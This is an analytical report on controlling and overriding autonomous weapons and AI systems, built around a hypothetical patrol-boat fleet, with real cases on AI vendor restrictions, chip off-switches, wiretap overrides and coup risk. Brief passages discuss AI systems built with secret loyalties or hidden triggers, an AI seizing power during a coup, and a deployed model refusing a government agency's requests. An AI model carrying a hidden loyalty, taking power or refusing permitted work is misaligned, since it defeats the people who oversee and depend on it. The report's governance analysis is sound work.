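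By then the government had backed away from the claim about backdoor access, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic to protect its models' integrity. The judge ruled the designation unlawful, finding that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism.

A federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government in the other case on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the department considered necessary and allowed by its contract. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority relied on Anthropic's statement that it builds restrictions into Claude. The judges in the majority had no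 reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche stated the government's position in April, saying that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Anthropic said it respectfully disagreed with the September ruling and pointed to its win in California. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

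The two rulings conflict less on the technical question than they appear to, because the California evidence concerned a model the department had already installed, which Anthropic could not access or change, while the appeals court was worried about how Anthropic might design Claude. A vendor can shape the next model before delivering it, and the customer cannot tell how by reading the weights. Restrictions can also interfere with a customer's work when the vendor means no harm. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners worked with the government on a fix.

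The department's tests protect it against obvious restrictions in a new model, but much less well against a hidden trigger. It can also decline the new model and keep the old one, which won't change. Customers who use a model through its maker's own service have no such protection, which is presumably why Anthropic could withdraw two models from everyone in June 2026. Every supplier of large models carries the risk of a hidden trigger, so that risk can justify testing all of them but is not by itself evidence that one company is more dangerous than its rivals.

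### Off-switches in AI chips

Some researchers want to build AI chips that let an outside authority stop the systems running on them. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie proposes putting thousands of small "security blocks" in each chip. Each block generates a random number, and the chip's operator must obtain a signed licence that matches it. The block checks the signature and prevents essential operations if it has no current licence. An old licence won't work because the random number is different each time. Because the blocks are independent, a thief would have to defeat a great many of them to get much use out of a chip.

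An earlier proposal, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), would put the check in firmware, the built-in software that starts a chip, and estimated that existing chips with common security features could support this within a year. But chip makers sign firmware updates, so a maker, or a thief with its key, could remove the check. Petrie's newer design puts the check in the hardware for greater security, so it can protect only chips that have not yet been made.

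A licence can also cover a fixed amount of computing, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would use up a licence for 10^21 operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. An authority that refused to renew the licence might therefore wait that long for the chip to stop or slow down.

The proposals differ on who would hold the keys. The 2024 design gives them to a regulator. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that governments or international bodies could use licences as a pause button, and warns that someone might forge licences. Petrie mentions requiring several parties to jointly approve a chip's use. These proposals leave open which governments would take part and what would happen to a key after a coup.

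These chips stop unless somebody gives permission, whereas the patrol boats carry on until somebody cancels their standing order. Keyholders can therefore stop the chips by refusing to sign licences. If each licence needs signatures from three of five keyholders, any three can halt every chip this way. A forged licence is a forged go order, so licences need the strictest protection against forgery. Whoever holds the keys also controls whose chips run, so a usurper could seize that control, and a lawful successor without the keys could not keep the chips running. These risks may be reasonable to accept for controlling dangerous AI systems, but they would be bad ones to accept for a country's coastal defence if another government issued the licences.

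### The example fleet's signing rule

The fleet needs one rule for ordinary updates, such as a better radar display, and a stricter one for the code that decides which orders a boat obeys:

1. **Ordinary updates** need two signatures. The navy's software office signs, and so does an independent laboratory that has built the program itself from the source code and compared hashes. For an AI model, which the laboratory cannot rebuild, it signs after testing. These updates cannot change the order-checking code, which is in separate memory.
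2. **Order-checking code** also needs three of the five root keyholders' signatures. A boat installs it only in port, after a technician has turned a switch on board.
3. **A new root file** needs three old signatures and three new ones, as well as the 30-day wait. No more than two keyholders may change at a time.
4. **Suppliers** sign what they deliver so that the navy can check it, but the boats accept no supplier's key. The navy keeps the source code, the build tools and a copy of every approved model, and it buys no chips that need a licence from abroad.
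5. **Trials** last 30 days on three boats in port before the rest of the fleet receives an update. An urgent repair can skip the trial if three root keyholders agree.
6. **An expired or failed update** never prevents a boat from accepting a stop order. The switch on the hull is wired directly to the engine controls, so no software can disable it.

If three root keyholders refuse to leave, the speaker and the chief justice can still pause the fleet together, and can recall it with the duty commander's signature. Technicians can then load a new root at the dock, but this should require signatures from two of the old keyholders and a published ruling from the country's highest court. The guards and technicians at the port must check the ruling, because the boat cannot.

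On day 12, all 40 boats are at sea, so the dismissed minister cannot use an update to change which orders they obey, even with an ally in the software office. The new minister's keys are entries in a list rather than a change to the code, so they can still reach the boats by radio. But nobody can repair a fault in a boat's order-checking code until the boat comes home. If a fault let strangers restart the boats, headquarters would have to recall the whole fleet, and the three silent boats would keep the fault until at least day 22.

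## Limiting emergency override credentials

If three root keyholders refuse to sign, a lawful government can regain control of the patrol boats only by sending technicians to each boat, which could take weeks. An emergency override credential, which is kept in reserve and bypasses normal approval, is meant to be faster. People in computing often call it a break-glass credential, after the glass pane that covers a fire alarm.

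Owners are sometimes locked out of their own systems. In October 2021 a faulty command cut Facebook's data centres off from the internet and disabled the tools engineers needed to repair the damage. They had to go to the data centres in person, and the company's services were down for about six hours. Owners can also lose access when a keyholder dies. When the founder of QuadrigaCX, a Canadian cryptocurrency exchange, died in 2018, the company said it could not get at its customers' money without him. Ontario's securities regulator later found that he had lost most of it through fraud. Officials should therefore check any claim that a key is lost before they use an override to replace it.

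### Ordinary break-glass practice

In many hospitals, a doctor normally can't open the record of a patient she isn't treating. In an emergency, she can state a reason and open it at once. The software logs what she did, and privacy staff review it later. These hospitals accept some snooping because a patient could die while a doctor waited for permission.

Companies protect the override more carefully. Microsoft advises its cloud customers to keep at least two emergency accounts that do not belong to any one employee, and to store the credentials in separate secure places. It also recommends setting an alarm for any sign-in and testing the accounts at least every 90 days. Many organisations also change the password after each use, or issue a temporary one that expires within hours.

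Later review deters a nurse from misusing an override out of curiosity, because she could lose her job, but it does not deter people planning a coup, who will appoint the reviewers if they win. An override that can stop armed forces therefore needs limits that work before or during its use.

### Athens, 2004–05

Telephone networks contain a similar override. When police have a warrant, the phone company can send them copies of a customer's calls without the customer knowing.

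In August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, intruders installed hidden software at Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile phone company. The software used the wiretapping function built into the company's switches to copy the calls of about 100 people and send them to 14 prepaid phones. The targets included the prime minister, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, and several activists.

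Prevelakis and Spinellis explain in *The Athens Affair* why Vodafone missed the taps for about seven months. The wiretapping function had arrived in a routine software upgrade in 2003. Vodafone had not bought the separate program that records each authorised request, so its staff had no list to compare with the active taps. The intruders' software also hid itself from technicians and could switch off the log. Engineers found it only because the intruders made a mistake in a January 2005 update that stopped some text messages from getting through.

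Vodafone removed the software in March 2005, which probably warned the intruders. It also lost access logs and destroyed visitor books that might have identified them. A Greek regulator fined the company €76 million. Nobody has found any recordings, so the number of calls the intruders listened to is unknown.

Prevelakis and Spinellis could not say in 2007 who was responsible. The Intercept's *A Death in Athens* (2015) reported that Greece had issued an arrest warrant for a CIA official. It also quoted an unnamed former US intelligence official, who said that the NSA had installed the taps with the Greek government's approval, to protect the Olympics, and secretly turned them back on afterwards. Leaked documents confirm that the NSA planned to send a team to the games, but the claim about the taps rests mainly on that one source. If he was right, the override's authorised user kept it after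 the permission ended, and the Greek government had no way to check.

### Salt Typhoon, 2024

Salt Typhoon is a hacking group, linked to the Chinese government, that broke into phone and internet companies. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the group breached at least nine major American providers, including Verizon and AT&T. By August 2025 the campaign had struck at least 200 American organisations and 80 countries, the Daily Herald reported. Defense One (2025) gave a figure of 600, but this was the number of organisations that the FBI had told of the group's interest in them.

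A joint statement by the FBI and CISA (2024) confirmed that the hackers stole customers' call records, got into the private communications of a limited number of people, and copied some information that was subject to court-ordered police requests. A foreign government could use such information to learn which of its spies the police were watching.

In December 2024, officials corrected early news reports that the hackers had concentrated on the wiretapping system, saying it was "one of several targets", according to The Record's *FBI, CISA say Chinese hackers are still lurking in US telecom systems*. Officials have not publicly said whether the hackers used the wiretapping function to listen to calls, as the intruders did in Athens. Salt Typhoon is therefore good evidence that spies want to get into such systems, but weaker evidence that they can operate them.

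Police systems are also vulnerable to attack. Bloomberg Government's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) describes an intrusion into the networks the FBI uses to manage wiretaps.

### The argument over exceptional access

Governments have long wanted a way to read encrypted messages with a warrant, known as exceptional access. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Keys under doormats*, fifteen computer scientists and security experts, argued against requiring it on three main grounds:

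1. **Old messages become vulnerable.** Good messaging systems use a new key for each conversation and then delete it, so a later theft reveals little. Exceptional access requires somebody to keep a key that can open old messages.
2. **Complexity creates faults.** Every extra function can interact with others in ways that nobody expected. When the NSA tested telephone switches built for lawful wiretapping, it found security problems in all of them.
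3. **The keys become a target.** Whoever steals them can read everything that the police can. Engineers would normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them among several people, but police want access too quickly for that.

They also asked who would hold the keys when the sender, the recipient and the software company were in different countries.

James Comey, then director of the FBI, had argued for access the year before. He said the police wanted to use "the front door, with clarity and transparency," and with court orders, rather than a secret back door. He argued that it would be better for companies to design access in from the start than to improvise it when police arrived with a warrant. Britain's prime minister, David Cameron, said the state should be able to read any form of communication if it had a signed warrant. In 2018 two officials at Britain's signals intelligence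 agency made a narrower proposal, in which a messaging company would silently add the police to a suspect's chat without changing the encryption. Critics objected that users could no longer trust the app to show them who was in a conversation.

Comey was right that a warrant can make access lawful, but a warrant doesn't stop a thief from using the same means of access. Abelson and colleagues made the stronger case on keys that open everyone's messages, but their case is less decisive against narrower schemes, and they asked governments for a concrete proposal to examine.

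### Does the argument apply to stopping weapons?

A key that could stop every weapon a country owns would attract attackers even more than one that could read the country's messages. Someone would also have to decide who held the key, and the code that checked it could contain faults.

But a limited stop key has advantages over a key for reading messages. A thief can read messages for months without anyone noticing, whereas headquarters would soon notice that 40 boats had stopped. A stolen stop key also doesn't expose past messages. Police want to read messages every day, while a fleet might need its override once in a decade, so it is practical to split the fleet's key among several officials. A fleet also has only a handful of keyholders, compared with the thousands of police agencies that might want access to a popular app.

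Reading a minister's messages may help plotters, but a false stop could disarm the troops who would resist them. The few hours it takes to notice and reverse the stop could be long enough for a coup.

### How an override could help a coup

The argument that a small group could use an override to seize power has five premises:

1. Armed units obey an override that bypasses their normal commanders.
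2. A small group obtains it.
3. The group can stop the units loyal to the constitution and leave its own running.
4. Nobody can restart the stopped units until the group has taken power.
5. The units left running obey the group, or at least do not resist it.

If all five hold, the group needs far fewer supporters than it would without the override.

A crewed unit may not satisfy the first premise for long, because soldiers whose vehicles stop can get out and walk. They can also change sides, as the guards in Tokyo did in 1945 when a general they recognised told them to. An uncrewed vehicle has no soldiers to do either. The group can obtain the credentials by theft or threats, or its members may already hold the right offices.

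The group also needs units that will obey it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could supply them. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, or the head of an AI project could build in a secret loyalty. The report's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum notes that even dictators now rely on other people to keep power. The report is mainly about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons development. An override could help a coup without such advanced AI, because even a simple boat can respond to a stop order.

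A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* added that people attempting such a coup would have to trust their AI systems to seize power and could not easily use humans to keep those systems under control. The attempt might therefore make it easier for the AI to take power for itself. An override would add to this danger if the plotters used it to stop forces that could otherwise intervene. This argument is plausible but untested, since nobody has attempted such a coup.

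In their Forethought report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) recommend that governments buy critical AI systems from several independent suppliers, and that AI projects audit their systems for secret loyalties. A single override covering every supplier's systems would undo much of the benefit of using several suppliers, so each supplier's systems should have a separate override.

### Is a stop-only credential safe?

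A credential that can only stop units can still decide a fight. Suppose ten uncrewed units guard a capital and plotters control three of them. If the plotters can stop five of the seven loyal units, they will outnumber the rest three to two without ordering an attack.

An override that stops all ten units or none would remove that advantage. But if the plotters also have 200 soldiers whom no code can stop, halting every uncrewed unit leaves those soldiers in control of the capital. An all-or-nothing stop is neutral only when neither side has much force that the override can't halt.

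Plotters can also make a general stop order selective by controlling which units receive it. They could jam their own units' receivers or send the order only through transmitters near loyal units. A quorum doesn't prevent this, because the order itself is genuine.

| Limit | What it prevents | What it delays or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-only power | Redirecting or restarting units | Selective stopping |
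| All-or-nothing stop | Naming only the loyal units | One faulty unit needs a separate kind of order |
| Quorum across rival institutions | One office acting alone | A genuine stop has to wait for enough signatures |
| Public notice | Secret use | It may tell an enemy that the coast is unguarded |
| Waiting period | A surprise stop | Every genuine stop |
| Automatic lapse | Use of an old, forgotten credential | Officials must keep replacing it |
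| Higher quorum to resume | Stopping everyone, then restarting friendly units | Recovery from a false stop |

The emergency credential should lapse, but a stop ordered with it should stay in force. If the stop ended automatically after two days, the boats would go back to intercepting ships without a signed resume order. A waiting period is better suited to restarting or changing keys than to a stop that may be needed to prevent an attack after a ceasefire.

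### A pause in blockchain lending

Compound is a lending service that runs as a set of programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Any four members of a six-person group can trigger its emergency pause by signing. They can halt new deposits, new loans, transfers between users and the seizure of borrowers' collateral. They cannot prevent customers from repaying loans or withdrawing money, and they cannot lift a pause themselves. Lifting it requires a vote by holders of Compound's tokens, with at least 400,000 votes in favour, and the process takes about a week.

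A designer who restricts an override has to predict correctly what will go wrong. In September 2021, a faulty update began giving some users far too many tokens, putting about 280,000 tokens, worth some $80 million, at risk. The group's narrow pause power did not cover those payments, so the group could not stop them, and the repair had to go through the week-long process.

There is no well-known case of the group of six abusing its power to pause. But some investors exploited the voting process that can lift a pause. In July 2024 they won a vote, by 682,191 to 633,636, to put 499,000 tokens, worth about $24 million, into a fund they had designed. They cancelled the plan after an outcry and a settlement. Requiring a large vote to resume offers little protection if a determined group can buy the votes. The group of six can also pause some loan markets and not others, though this selective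 power does less harm in lending than it would in a coup.

### The example fleet's override rule

The patrol boats already have a partial override, since any two of the speaker, the chief justice and the chief of the defence staff can stop the fleet when two people claim to be minister. The full rule extends this to a minister who is dead, missing or without keys:

1. **Two of three.** Each of the three officials keeps a sealed override key in a separate building. In war, two of them also need the third official or the duty commander.
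2. **Pause only, and every boat.** The keys cannot recall, disable or restart a boat, or change which keys it accepts. The order has no space for a boat's number.
3. **One moment.** The boats pause together, 12 hours after the officials sign. A boat that hears the order later pauses at once.
4. **Alarm and notice.** Breaking a seal sets off an alarm in the offices of all five root keyholders. Headquarters announces the pause within an hour, or in war after the boats are working again.
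5. **One use.** Each key works once and expires after a year. Three of the five root keyholders must approve a replacement.
6. **A harder restart.** Three of the five root keyholders must sign along with the minister and the duty commander, and the order restarts every boat. Under the original list, two officials could confirm the minister, so plotters who controlled those two could have helped both to stop the fleet and to restart it.

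The old minister dies on day 12 and his records burn, leaving his honest successor without keys. The speaker and the chief justice check her appointment and sign, and the 37 boats in contact pause 12 hours later. That is no later than the slowest boat would have stopped before, but the average boat carries on about six hours longer. The override cannot reach the three silent boats until they are back in contact. If an attack has also killed two of the three officials, the override fails. The surviving official, the auditor-general and the head of the electoral commission can still together install the new minister's keys. She can then stop the boats herself, though in war she also needs the duty commander's signature.

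**A coup with two keyholders.** Suppose the chief of the defence staff leads the coup and forces the chief justice to sign. In peacetime they can order the pause, but the alarm gives everyone else 12 hours' warning. The other three root keyholders, together with the minister and the duty commander, are just enough to cancel it. If they sign within two hours, every boat in contact receives the cancellation by hour 14, so none is idle for more than two hours. The plotters cannot pause the fleet again with the same keys. But if they jam the cancellation or capture a third root keyholder, the boats stay idle. The rule also does not stop the plotters' soldiers on land.

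An enemy who steals one override key cannot use it alone, and any boat that receives an override order with only one signature reports it. A stolen ordinary key is more dangerous. The duty commander may pause a single boat for safety, so a thief with a copy of his key could pause all 40 one at a time, or only the ones guarding a particular harbour. This is tolerable in peacetime, because headquarters can cancel the key and restart the boats. In war, every pause sent by radio should need two signatures, so a second watch officer should be on duty beside the commander to co-sign pauses for single boats.

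## Testing whether the arrangement works

So far the only evidence that the patrol boats' rules work is arithmetic. Rules that look sound one at a time can still fail together, so the navy has to test the whole arrangement. It should set its requirements before the first drill, because testers who choose them afterwards can always find one that the result meets.

### What to measure

The arrangement needs five measures. The required values are invented, like the fleet:

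1. **Time from decision to confirmed stop.** The clock starts when somebody with lawful authority decides to stop the boats. It ends when headquarters has received each boat's report that it has paused. The limit is 72 hours for every boat.
2. **Share of boats reached.** At least 90 percent of all 40 boats, including any that are out of contact, must receive the order within 24 hours of the decision.
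3. **Genuine stop orders refused.** Boats must refuse fewer than 1 percent of those that arrive.
4. **Forged or unauthorised orders obeyed.** No boat may change what it is doing because of one.
5. **Time for a successor to gain control with no help from the predecessor.** The successor must be able to command 90 percent of the boats within 24 hours.

Testers should always report the third and fourth measures together, because a boat can avoid obeying forgeries by refusing every order, including genuine ones. Missile warning involves a similar trade-off. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, describes US rules from 2011 under which the rate of false reports is adjustable but can never be zero. Commanders facing short-range missiles accept more false reports to get warnings sooner, but warnings of a nuclear attack on the United States leave little room for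 error.

### How nuclear forces test the order to launch

US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, measures how reliably crews carry out a launch order. The measure appears in its *Guidelines for Nuclear Weapon System Operational Testing and Reporting*, a June 2020 instruction that it released in part to the Nautilus Institute, a research group that Hayes directs. Hayes's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) gives its definition as the chance that a crew gets a genuine launch order and then completes every step needed to fire. The measure covers the period from the transmission of the message to the release of the weapon, during which the crew has to receive, decode and authenticate the order and unlock the weapon.

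Strategic Command uses this figure to find faults and trends, but leaves it out of the weapon reliability figures in its war plans. Hayes gives an example of why that matters. If a missile works 90 percent of the time and its crew receives and carries out the order 85 percent of the time, the chance that both go right is

0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765

The real figures are secret.

The fleet's clock starts at the decision to stop so that it includes any delay before the order is sent. That delay may be short for a president with an aide and a briefcase at hand, but a successor without keys could spend most of the total time finding people to sign.

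Strategic Command also grades the radio links between its airborne command posts and the missile silos. A link that works at least 99 percent of the time over a year is rated green, and one below 96 percent is rated red. The example fleet, with 37 of its 40 boats in contact, would score 92.5 percent, which is red. That standard is probably too strict for boats because, unlike silos, they move.

Under Air Force Global Strike Command's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E)* (2023), each missile squadron sends a set of test commands to its missiles every month, and an aircraft checks the radios at each base at least twice a month. Crews also simulate launches up to the point of firing.

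### Is there a similar measure for orders to stop?

No equivalent measure for recalling or ending a nuclear attack appears to be public. Strategic Command may have a secret one, since most of its instruction remains classified and the Joint Chiefs' 1984 procedures had a chapter on termination messages.

The closest public evidence is an "Inhibit Test" in the Air Force's instruction. Crews run it on each silo about a week before preparing the silo for a simulated launch. The name suggests a check on the "inhibit launch" orders that Costlow described, but the list of tests does not explain what it checks. A silo also fails only if it has a fault that would prevent a launch, so one that ignored an order to inhibit could still pass.

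Rocket ranges have a public reliability standard for the systems that stop a rocket in flight. The FAA (2011), the US aviation regulator, sets the same 99.9 percent requirement as the Range Commanders Council for a destruct system and its ground controls, and operators must show by analysis that they meet it. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US regulations, still listed the requirement for ground controls in February 2026. Newer rules base the required reliability on the harm a failure could do. According to guidance in the Federal Register (2025), an operator that relies on ending the flight to protect the public needs a "highly reliable" system if a foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.01 expected casualties, and a less reliable one is enough if the figure is between 0.001 and 0.01.

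The FAA (2012) also requires operators to test every combination of control desk and transmitter site. The fleet should do the same. Any three of its five root keyholders can sign a change of keys, which makes ten possible groups. If headquarters has two transmitters, there are 20 combinations to test. A yearly drill with the same three officials and the same transmitter would test only one of the 20.

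### How many clean drills are enough?

If a boat refuses 1 percent of genuine stop orders, the chance that it accepts 300 in a row is

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

or about 5 percent. After 300 drills without a refusal, testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the refusal rate is under 1 percent. In general, after n independent drills with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about

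3 / n

Thirty drills without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is under 10 percent. This estimate comes from the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder to surgeons about the rule, credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. Surgeons need the rule because a new technique can look safe when nothing has gone wrong in the first few operations.

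A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the fleet would need about 475 drills, rather than 300, to support a claim of "under 1 percent".

The drill results also have to be independent. One order sent to all 40 boats produces 40 results, so eight such drills produce 320. Those are good evidence about faults that affect boats separately, such as a corroded antenna. But all the boats run the same software, so for a software fault the navy has closer to eight results, enough to show only that the failure rate is under 31 percent. Succession is even harder to test with drills. At two succession drills a year, 30 clean ones would take 15 years. No navy will ever prove by drills alone that its succession plan is 99 percent reliable, so it also has to rely on reviewing the design.

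Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using the limit as a best estimate, in order to be cautious, can lead to worse decisions. For example, the navy might have an old order-checking program that refuses 5 percent of genuine orders and a new one that refused none in 30 drills. If the navy treats the new program's 10 percent limit as its expected failure rate, it will keep the old program. But if every failure rate seemed equally likely before the drills, the new program's expected rate is 1 in 32, or about 3 percent. Winkler and colleagues recommend using everything known about a system, including evidence from before the trials.

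None of this works for forged orders. If boats refuse 300 test forgeries, testers learn only that boats refuse the kinds of forgery the testers thought of, and an enemy will look for one they missed.

### Why drills make the arrangement look better than it is

People usually know that a drill is coming. According to the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *Minuteman III test launch showcases readiness of US nuclear deterrent*, planning for each test launch begins six months to a year ahead. For a simulated launch, Air Force Global Strike Command notifies the base about 180 days in advance. Crews practise a script on a trainer, and technicians fix any silo that fails the earlier checks. Some of this is unavoidable in work on live nuclear missiles, and the Air Force forbids maintenance done solely to make a test succeed. But the result shows only how crews perform when they have rehearsed and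 their equipment has recently been checked.

A small drop in each keyholder's availability can greatly increase the chance that too few answer. If each root keyholder answers 99 percent of the time in a scheduled drill, the chance that fewer than three of the five answer is about 1 in 100,000. If each answers only 70 percent of the time at three in the morning, the chance is about 1 in 6. The fleet should therefore choose the times of its drills at random and tell only a few safety staff.

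Cooperative keyholders can also hide a gap in the plan. An outgoing minister who wants the drill to go well will mention where the phone list is, and nobody will notice that the plan depended on him. He and his staff should answer no questions during a succession drill.

The equipment looks more reliable in peacetime than it would in a war. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2019 that he had not lost contact with the nuclear force in 27 months, but the force was not under attack during that time. Hayes cites a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later a US defense secretary, who argued that a single figure for connectivity in a nuclear war would mean little. He expected that aircraft would fly in and out of range, batteries would run down, and operators would improvise in ways they could not rehearse.

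Surprise drills are risky because officials who have had many may mistake a real order for another drill, and an enemy could attack while the boats are paused. Most boats should therefore check a drill order and report that they would have paused, while a few, chosen at random, actually pause. The word "drill" has to be inside the signed part of the order so that nobody can remove it and reuse the signature.

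### Six tests, in order

The simplest tests come first, because there is little point in holding a succession drill with judges and ministers if the boats still obey forged orders.

| Test | What the testers do | Sign of failure | Design choice to revisit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged stop | Sign with the wrong key, alter one field, or send an override with one signature | A boat pauses | The order-checking code |
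| Replayed stop | Record a real pause, restart the boats, and play it back | A boat pauses again | How boats store the time of the last order, and whether routine messages should list stops already lifted |
| Genuine stop over a poor link | Block four messages in five and set some clocks wrong | A boat refuses the order, or is still working after three days | Repeats, time limits and spare radios |
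| Lost keyholder | Remove two root keyholders without warning | The other three cannot sign within six hours | Deputies, locations and the size of the quorum |
| Hostile predecessor | Let the old minister keep his keys and try to restart the boats | The successor needs something from him, or his key works after its cancellation | Who holds the root keys |
| Disputed succession | Give the officials two claimants with conflicting papers | Officials install the wrong claimant, or restart the boats before settling the dispute | Who decides, and on what evidence |

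The replay test should include some boats that missed both the original pause and the order lifting it, because these boats can still accept a recording as a new order.

Drills of a disputed succession need the most care. If the new minister is lawful in every drill, officials who sign anything will get a perfect score. In about half the drills, the claimant should be a usurper with convincing papers, so that the right response is to refuse. Lawyers who take no part in the drill should decide beforehand which claimant is lawful. Even 15 usurper drills without a mistake would support only the claim that officials wrongly accept a usurper less than about 20 percent of the time, and they could not show how officials would behave at gunpoint.

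### The example fleet from day 12 to day 22

In this run, the country is at peace. The minister is lawfully dismissed at noon on day 12, keeps his keys and refuses to help. His successor decides at once to pause the fleet.

| Time | Event | Boats confirmed paused |
|---|---|---|
| Day 12, 12:00 | The new minister decides to pause the fleet and makes new keys | 0 |
| Day 12, 18:00 | Three root keyholders have checked her appointment and signed. Headquarters starts sending the key notice and her order | 0 |
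| Day 13, 06:00 | The last of the 37 boats in contact pauses and reports | 37 |
| Day 13, 09:00 | The old minister borrows a transmitter and orders the boats to resume. They refuse, because they have cancelled his key | 37 |
| Day 15, 12:00 | The three silent boats have missed six messages and pause by themselves | 37 |
| Day 22, 12:00 | The three boats regain contact, accept the notice and the order, and report | 40 |

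The fleet meets the second requirement, since 37 of the 40 boats (92.5 percent) receive the order within 18 hours, even though headquarters transmits nothing for the first six. The successor gains control of the same 37 boats in that time without her predecessor's help, which meets the fifth requirement. No boat changes what it is doing because of an unauthorised order. No boat refuses a genuine order either, but 37 acceptances support only the claim that boats refuse fewer than about 8 percent of genuine orders, so the third requirement remains unproven.

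The fleet fails the first requirement because headquarters cannot confirm that every boat has stopped until 240 hours after the decision, and the limit is 72. In peacetime the three silent boats have stopped by hour 72, but headquarters can only infer this from a rule in their software, and a boat that has lost its radio may have other faults. Under the wartime limit of ten days, they would not have stopped by then.

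The navy could pass the test by counting only boats in contact. The Air Force does something similar when it scores a silo that is off alert as "no test". That is reasonable for measuring how well missiles work, but a fleet that did it could score 100 percent with half its boats out of contact. Shortening the wartime limit would stop the silent boats sooner, but it would also make jamming more useful to an enemy, and headquarters still could not confirm that the boats had stopped.

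A better remedy is a second radio on each boat that uses a different route, such as a satellite. If it worked on each silent boat 90 percent of the time, it would reach all three only 73 percent of the time (0.9³). To reach all three 95 percent of the time, it would have to work on each about 98.3 percent of the time, and by the 3/n rule the navy would need about 175 trials without a failure to support that figure. Until then, headquarters should assume that a silent boat is still following its old orders, warn ships in its area, and send a vessel to find it.
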